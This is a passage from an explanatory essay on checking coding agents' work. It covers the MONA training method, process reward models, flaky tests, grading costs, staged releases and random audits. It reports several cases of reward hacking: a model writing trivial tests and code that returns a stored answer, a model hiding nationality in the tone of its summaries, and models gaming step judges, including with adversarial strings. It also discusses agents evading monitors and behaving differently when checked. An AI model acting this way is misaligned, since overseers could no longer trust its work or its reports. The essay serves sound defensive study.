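Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two steps, and a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the first step will be, made without seeing what happens next. Under MONA, the agent gets no reward in the first step for making the second one easier to cheat on.

Google DeepMind tested a training method called MONA on programming problems. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a problem, and another model scored them for correctness but not for coverage. The first model then wrote a program and was rewarded for how many of its own tests the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that did little more than return that answer. It earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned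 lower rewards but did better on the good tests, although both models had received the same kind of feedback.

For example, suppose trivial tests and thorough tests both score 1 for correctness, and the program then passes all the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving trivial tests 2 and thorough tests 1.6, so the model drifts towards writing trivial tests. MONA gives both kinds 1, so training doesn't favour either. If the overseer adds even a small bonus for coverage, thorough tests score higher.

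The experiment is artificial in some ways. The researchers told the model it was a bad programmer, so that it would have something to learn, and they gave it control over its own tests. A team that already has a good separate set of tests could use those for the reward. Farquhar and colleagues have in mind future tasks for which people can't write such tests or recognise the cheating.

MONA's advice for training is in one way the opposite of measuring further from the code, because the approval must not depend on what happens after the step. The researchers tested this rule with loan applications. A model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its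 summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. MONA prevented this, but the hidden signal returned when the approval was based on the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task.

With MONA, as with decoupled approval, an overseer can only approve steps whose value is clear in advance, so the agent won't learn brilliant moves that nobody expected. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise more monitoring instead.

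The main objection to process supervision is that judgements of single steps are themselves easy to game. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a written solution. They trained a small language model on competition mathematics with these scores as its only reward. Its scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but it got fewer than 4% of the answers right. About 43% of the rise came from style. One reward model encouraged elaborate but faulty reasoning, and the other encouraged solutions with so little content that they contained no errors.

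The problems were probably too hard for so small a model whatever the reward, which makes its low accuracy less damning. The judges still should not have given it nearly full marks. One of them also kept giving high scores to solutions after the researchers had attached them to the wrong questions. But these were small judges of mathematical reasoning, and larger ones may do better. In another test, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The best string raised the smallest judge's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but a larger version's average rose only from 0.29 to 0.35.

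Steps may also be harder to judge in an agent's work than in mathematics. A wrong proof contains a first wrong line, but an agent can fail because it never ran a necessary check, so no single step is clearly at fault. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason its method for finding the first mistake improved less on agents' tasks than on mathematics. The paper also weakens the contrast between the two approaches, because its models got better at finding mistakes even though their reward depended only on the final judgement.

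Supporters of process supervision can reply that an overseer should choose steps small enough to judge well, and that cheating within one step is usually easier to spot than a plan spread over many. Farquhar and colleagues defend MONA this way. Supporters of outcome supervision can reply that better tests would solve many of the same problems, as they would have in the programming experiment. Copied solutions, however, would pass the better tests too.

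Several proposals combine the two. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method for code generation that rewards good reasoning only when the program also runs correctly. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) selects training examples by judging the agent's steps, with the original programmer's fix as a guide. A session is rated well if the agent finds the evidence needed for such a fix before making it, and poorly if the agent goes straight to a change that passes.

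How easily an agent can satisfy a judge of its process probably depends on what the judge checks. Judging whether a step shows good reasoning is subjective, and fluent writing can sway the judge. The Qwen Team's monitor instead checks the record of whether the agent opened the page with the published fix. Fluent writing can't change that record, but the agent can find a route to the fix that the monitor doesn't recognise. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) makes the general point that monitoring intermediate steps gives a model something new to game. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. They expect less evasion under MONA, because hiding a shortcut from the monitor earns the agent no extra approval for the step.

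## Cost, delay and coverage

Agents make so many changes that few teams would test every change to the invoice export in a real browser, on machines the agent can't reach, and then have somebody read the agent's log and code. Checks far from the code usually take longer than unit tests, fail more often when the code is correct and try fewer cases, so a team that relied on them alone would miss faults that unit tests catch.

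### Running time

Google's (2010) time limits for its own tests give a rough idea of the difference, though they are old. A small test, roughly a unit test, could run for up to 60 seconds and couldn't use a network, a database or files. A medium test could run for up to 300 seconds and connect several parts of a program on one machine. A large test, such as an end-to-end test, could run for 900 seconds or more.

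*Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration*, by Leinen, Elsner and colleagues, reports actual running times from 2022 and 2023 records at CQSE, a software company with about 30 developers on the product studied. Tests that operate the product through its web interface took 19 seconds each on average. Every time a developer submits code, the company runs about 1,100 of these tests in eight parallel jobs that take 36 minutes on average.

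Training an agent takes far more grading than that. Suppose developers grade 8,000 attempts. A check that takes 10 seconds would need 22 machine-hours, and one that takes 10 minutes would need 1,333. The wait depends on how many attempts the developers grade at once. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a system for training coding agents, runs 16 tasks with eight attempts each, or 128 environments in parallel, for each model update. At that rate, 8,000 attempts would take 63 rounds. If training paused for every round of grading, the 10-second check would add about ten minutes altogether and the 10-minute check would add over ten hours.

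*VerlTool* (2025), another training system, sets a limit between these two, allowing up to 300 seconds for computing the reward and 20 minutes for a whole attempt. An attempt that runs out of time scores zero and is not used for training, even if the program was correct but slow to test. A slow check matters most when the agent's work is quick. *SWE-MiniSandbox* gives the agent at most 300 seconds, so a ten-minute check would take at least twice as long as the work it grades.

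Isolation takes time too, though not much. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of running an agent's environment, from simple containers to separate virtual machines. Over an attempt with 150 actions, the fastest took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5, not counting the model's own thinking or the grading. The difference comes to 5,316 machine-hours over a million attempts, but only 42 over 8,000. Most of the time added by strong isolation goes to starting the environment. The slowest start took up to 110 times as long as the fastest for a trivial task, but about 1.9 times as long when the task included copying a project and running its tests. A grader that starts a fresh environment for every test, as SplitBench does for some tasks, repeats this delay each time. The researchers work for Daytona,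 which sells hosted sandboxes, and a hosted sandbox started fastest in their tests, so an independent replication would be useful.

Building the test environment may be the larger expense. Before a grader can run a project's tests, someone has to install everything the project depends on, find the relevant tests and write a script that runs them. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated tools manage this for only a limited share of projects, and that many private or old projects have no usable tests. Its verifier avoids this problem by not running the code. It writes questions about a proposed change, sends helper agents to search the project for answers, and compares the change with a known good fix. Models trained on its scores solved 62.0%, 50.0% and 35.2% of the tasks on three benchmarks, against 62.4%, 51.3% and 35.7% for models trained on real test results.

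A check at distance zero thus did almost as well as running the tests, at least for one small model. But the verifier was trained on results from real tests, which somebody had to run first, and it needs a correct fix for comparison. Similar benchmark scores also don't show that the verifier would be as hard to game as the tests if training went on much longer.

### Tests that fail for no good reason

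A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The cause may be a slow network, another test using the same database, or a script that looks for a button before the page has finished loading.

Larger tests have more ways to go wrong like this. Listfield (2017), in *Where do our flaky tests come from?*, examined the 4.2 million tests that Google ran at the time. In one week, 0.5% of small tests, 1.6% of medium tests and 14% of large tests gave a flaky result at least once. Tests that control a browser through WebDriver were also unreliable, but Listfield attributes much of this to their size. These figures are nearly ten years old, and today's tools may do better.

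Even a low rate of false test failures can make a grader reject a lot of correct work. Suppose a grader has 100 tests and accepts a program only if all of them pass. If each test wrongly fails a correct program 0.5% of the time, and the failures are independent, the program passes all 100 with a probability of 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The grader therefore rejects correct work about 39% of the time.

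The usual remedy is to rerun a failed test and accept the program if the test passes the second time. A false rejection then requires two failures in a row, which lowers the rate to about 0.25%. But some faults are also intermittent. If the export produces a wrong total in half of all runs, for instance because two parts of the program sometimes write to the same file at once, a test with one retry will pass the program 75% of the time.

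| Rule for each test (illustrative figures) | Grader rejects a correct program | Fault that shows in half of all runs passes one test |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 39% | 50% |
| Up to one retry | 0.25% | 75% |
| Up to five retries | Almost never | 98% |
| Ten runs, at least eight must pass | 0.15% | 5% |

The last rule keeps both kinds of error low but takes ten times as many runs. An agent that is allowed to resubmit its work benefits from retries even if the team never reruns a test. Code with the intermittent fault, submitted five times without changes, would have a 97% chance of passing the test at least once.

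Leinen and colleagues estimated the false rejections from CQSE's records. Without retries, about 67% of the company's test runs would have failed because of at least one flaky test. One retry would have cut this to 3.4%, and two to 0.2%. One retry helps less at CQSE than in the table because the flakiness is uneven. Two thirds of the tests never gave a flaky result, but the worst gave one in 10% of its runs, so it would fail twice in a row about 1% of the time. Repairing a few bad tests may therefore help as much as adding another retry for every test.

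Real tests don't fail independently, either. CQSE's actual rate without retries would have been 52% rather than 67%. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters that failed together, averaging 13.5 tests each. When one cause makes 13 tests fail at once, it spoils one run of the grader instead of 13, so false rejections are rarer than the formula predicts. Retries may also help less, because an outage that lasts an hour will spoil an immediate retry too.

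*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) examines automatic builds, which compile and test a project, in 1,960 open-source Java projects during 2023 and 2024. Of the builds whose result changed when rerun, 29% needed more than one rerun before it changed. Developers waited an average of 19 hours for the final result of a rerun build, compared with about 20 minutes for other builds. Half of the waits for rerun builds were two hours or less. Part of the delay was probably the time before somebody noticed the failure and tried again. An agent could retry at once, but it might also get into the habit of dismissing real failures as flaky.

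*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 84% of the cases where a passing test at Google began to fail involved a flaky test, and that developers sometimes dismissed a failure that later proved real. Google let engineers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. A 15-minute test marked this way takes 45 minutes to report a real fault.

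Most of the cost of flaky tests is people's time. At CQSE, rerunning a test cost 0.02 cents, while having a developer investigate a failed run cost $5.67. Flaky tests took up at least 2.5% of the developers' working time, mostly spent investigating failures and repairing tests. Atlassian's *Taming Test Flakiness* estimates that the company loses over 150,000 developer hours a year to reruns of one part of Jira, its project-tracking product.

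These costs led CQSE to raise its limit from one retry to five. According to the table, five retries would let an intermittent fault through almost every time. The company also logs each flaky failure and reviews the worst tests every week. That precaution seems necessary, because a quarter of its repairs to flaky tests involved changing the product. In the comments on the 2017 Google post, Listfield says that when stable tests became flaky, one team traced the change in behavior to particular code changes, and the cause was a product bug one time in six.

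When tests randomly fail correct code during training, the errors mostly average out. A rule that allows many retries can do more lasting harm, because it passes code with intermittent faults nearly every time, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid them.

### Fewer cases and vaguer failures

A distant test exercises more of the program than a unit test but takes longer, so a team can run fewer of them. Suppose the export has to handle 12 months, three currencies, discounted and full-price invoices, cancelled and valid invoices, and two file formats. That makes 288 combinations. At a twentieth of a second each, unit tests could try all of them in about 14 seconds. At 30 seconds each, browser sessions would need 2.4 hours, and a team with ten minutes to spare could try only 20 combinations.

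The number of combinations also grows faster than the program. Graves describes a simple social network with six servers and three databases, where testing every route from end to end is already difficult. Each new service multiplies the routes. Graves therefore recommends splitting a large test at a convenient boundary where possible, such as the point where the web page calls the server, and testing the two sides separately.

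A failed browser session also gives little idea of where the fault is. If the total in the file is wrong, the mistake could be in the query, the function, the service, the page or the test itself. A failed unit test usually comes with a list of the function calls that led to the failure, but Graves notes that the list is little help when the calls pass between several programs. Google gives each request an identifier so that engineers can follow it through the logs of every program it reaches. Large tests also tend to span several teams' work, and a test that nobody owns doesn't get maintained.

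A vague failure message makes an agent search longer and may lead it to patch the wrong place. If a query wrongly includes a cancelled €250 invoice, for example, the agent might subtract €250 from the total in the file instead of fixing the query. But a detailed message also helps the agent fit its code to the test. A team may therefore want detailed feedback from the tests the agent works with and very little from the test that decides whether to accept the work.

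Many teams judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests run. Researchers disagree about how reliable this measure is. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) made 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and measured how many planted faults (mutations) each set found. Among sets with the same number of tests, coverage correlated only weakly to moderately with the number of faults found, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted it no better.

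*Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) studied hundreds of projects and found that the share of lines a test suite runs predicted fairly well how many mutations it detects. Part of the disagreement is about how to treat the number of tests. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argued against comparing only test sets of equal size, because this produces unrepresentative sets. Teams normally raise coverage by adding tests, so they can expect to find more faults when they do, even if coverage predicts little beyond what the number of tests already predicts.

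Both sides measured tests written by people or generated by a program, with no attempt to deceive anyone. Coverage records only whether the tests run the code, which is the first term of the detection formula. An agent told to reach 90% coverage could write tests that call every function and check nothing. A single browser session might also run nearly every line of the export while trying only one month and checking only that a file arrives. Low coverage is probably a more useful signal than high coverage, because tests can't detect a fault in code they don't run.

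High coverage can also hide the failures that Zhao and colleagues found most often in SpecBench. Separate tests of joining tables and grouping rows could together run every line of a database program without any query doing both. The researchers suggest that the gap grows with program size because connections between features multiply much faster than tests of single features. More rounds of revision against the same visible tests didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often widened. Extra computing time would probably be better spent testing new combinations of features than making more attempts at the old tests.

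### Outcomes that appear after release

Some failures appear only when people use the software. Graves reports that changes to configuration, such as network settings, were the leading cause of major outages at Google, and that one untested change caused a global outage in 2013. Unit tests rarely read the live configuration. Other faults appear only under heavy traffic or when users do something unexpected.

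The most distant checks can be the hardest to tamper with and still come too late to prevent harm. Suppose the firm uses the export to prepare its quarterly sales tax return, and the export leaves out an invoice dated 31 March. The error may come to light months later, when the tax office compares the return with a customer's records. An agent would find that comparison extremely hard to fake, but by the time it happens the firm has filed a false return and may owe a penalty.

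Delays of a few hours matter too when an agent works quickly. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports that a test broken by a newly submitted change takes one to two hours to start failing in Google's main test system. Finding and reversing the change takes at least another half hour and sometimes several hours, so the developer may not hear of it for four hours or more. An agent that finished a change every ten minutes would make 24 more in four hours, and some of them could depend on the broken one.

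Staged release limits the harm from faults that earlier checks missed. The team first gives the new version to a small share of its users or machines, often called the canary. It then compares error rates and other measurements from the canary with those from the old version. If they look normal, the team extends the release step by step, and if they don't, it goes back to the old version. Google also runs what Graves calls probers, simple tests that repeatedly do something predictable on the live system, such as searching for a word and confirming that some result appears.

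As Graves points out, any fault found at this stage is already affecting users. A small first stage affects fewer users but also misses rarer faults. Suppose a service has 20,000 customers and a fault affects one in a thousand. A first stage with 1% of the customers includes 200 people, and there is only an 18% chance that the fault affects any of them. At full release it would affect about 20. For the team to detect the fault, an affected customer also has to notice it, or it has to change something the team measures.

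A stage can also be too short. If the team tries the new export on a few customers from the 10th to the 17th of the month, it won't see what happens to invoices dated the 31st. Going back to the old version restores the code, but it can't recall an email or make leaked bank details secret again. A program that can detect which stage it is in can also behave well during the first stage and differently later, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. Staged release therefore suits faults that are common, quickly visible and reversible. Where the harm would be permanent, the team has to check before release.

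Developers can also use users' reactions in training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team calls users the most faithful verifiers and describes collecting signals from what users write to an agent and how they behave after it has done some work. Using these signals raised a model's score on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. But users can react only to what they notice. The bookkeeper would complain at once about a missing button, but might overlook a slightly wrong total and thank the agent for the file.

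### Layers of checking

The Qwen Team judges a check by its scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A check is scalable if developers can afford to run it on as many attempts as training requires. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects the user's real intent. It is robust if its verdicts stay accurate on varied and hostile inputs, including work from a model being trained to pass the check.

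In the team's view, most checks meet only two of the three criteria of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests are scalable and relatively robust but capture only a small part of what the code is intended to do. Model judges are scalable and faithful, but a model that keeps improving can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them. Calling unit tests relatively robust seems generous, given how often agents have fitted code to them or edited them. The description is more plausible for tests that the agent can neither see nor change.

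If no single check meets all three criteria, a team can combine several. A sensible arrangement for the invoice export might have three layers.

| Layer | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal checks on every change | Seconds per change | Covers details but not whether the bookkeeper can use the export | Low if the agent can see or edit them |
| Isolated end-to-end check before acceptance | Minutes per job | Covers the main things the bookkeeper does | High against tampering, lower if the agent can predict the cases |
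| Deep audit of randomly chosen jobs | Hours per job, so only for a few | Can cover copied code, readability and agreement with the books | High if the agent can't tell which jobs the team will audit |

The agent would run the internal checks itself and use the detailed results to find its mistakes. The end-to-end check would run on separate machines with new invoices and return little more than a pass or a fail. An auditor would compare several months of results with the books, look through a log the agent couldn't alter, and read the code.

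Running the short checks first saves money. If the 10-second check rejects 60% of the 8,000 attempts, only 3,200 go on to the 10-minute check. The two checks together take 556 machine-hours, instead of the 1,333 needed to run the 10-minute check on every attempt. This approach depends on the short check rarely rejecting correct work, because work it rejects never reaches the later layers. Each layer also adds false rejections. If three layers each wrongly rejected 5% of the correct work that reached them, about 14% of all correct work would be lost.

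Google already uses layers of this kind for ordinary mistakes. It runs a limited set of tests before a developer submits a change and a comprehensive set afterwards. Kondareddy and colleagues added a layer in between. About every 20 minutes, a machine-learning model picks the tests most likely to have just broken, and the system runs those first. Running a quarter of the tests, chosen by the model, caught 85% of the breakages, and the median time to detect a newly broken test fell from 107 to 37 minutes.

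Using a model to select what to audit works well for accidental faults, which tend to follow past patterns. It may work less well against an agent in training, which could learn to put its faults in work the model seldom selects. The main argument for choosing audits at random is that the agent has no pattern to learn.

Auditing a small share of jobs can reveal that an agent cheats habitually, but it will miss most individual cases. Suppose a team audits 5% of jobs and an audit catches 80% of the cheats it examines. Each cheat has a 4% chance of being caught. If an agent cheats on 50 jobs, the chance that all 50 go undetected is 0.96⁵⁰, or 13%. The team will probably learn that the agent cheats, but on average it will catch only two of the 50 cases. It will then have to search the agent's earlier work for the rest.

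The 13% figure assumes that each audit of a cheat has an independent 80% chance of catching it. But an agent that has found one good trick may use it every time, and auditors who overlook it once will probably overlook it again. If there is a 20% chance that auditors never recognise the trick and an 80% chance that they always do, the chance that all 50 cheats escape rises to 26%, and more audits can't bring it below 20%. In that case, varying what the auditors look for would help more than auditing more jobs.

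Audits this rare would also deter cheating only weakly in training. If a pass earns one point and nothing else catches cheating, the penalty for a discovered cheat would have to be 24 points to cancel the average gain from cheating. A penalty that large would give the model a strong incentive to find tricks that auditors miss. It may be wiser to use most audits to test whether the cheaper checks still work, and to send every job that could do permanent harm through the full set of checks.

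The layers can improve one another. Google runs some large tests mainly to record the traffic between its services, then replays the recordings in smaller, faster tests that engineers use while they work. Graves recommends turning any fault that a person finds by hand into an automated test. For coding agents, this means a person doesn't have to find the same fault again, but once the agent can see the new test, it can fit its code to that test too. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, and that developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. A budget for checking agents should therefore include the cost of writing new tests as well as running the old ones.
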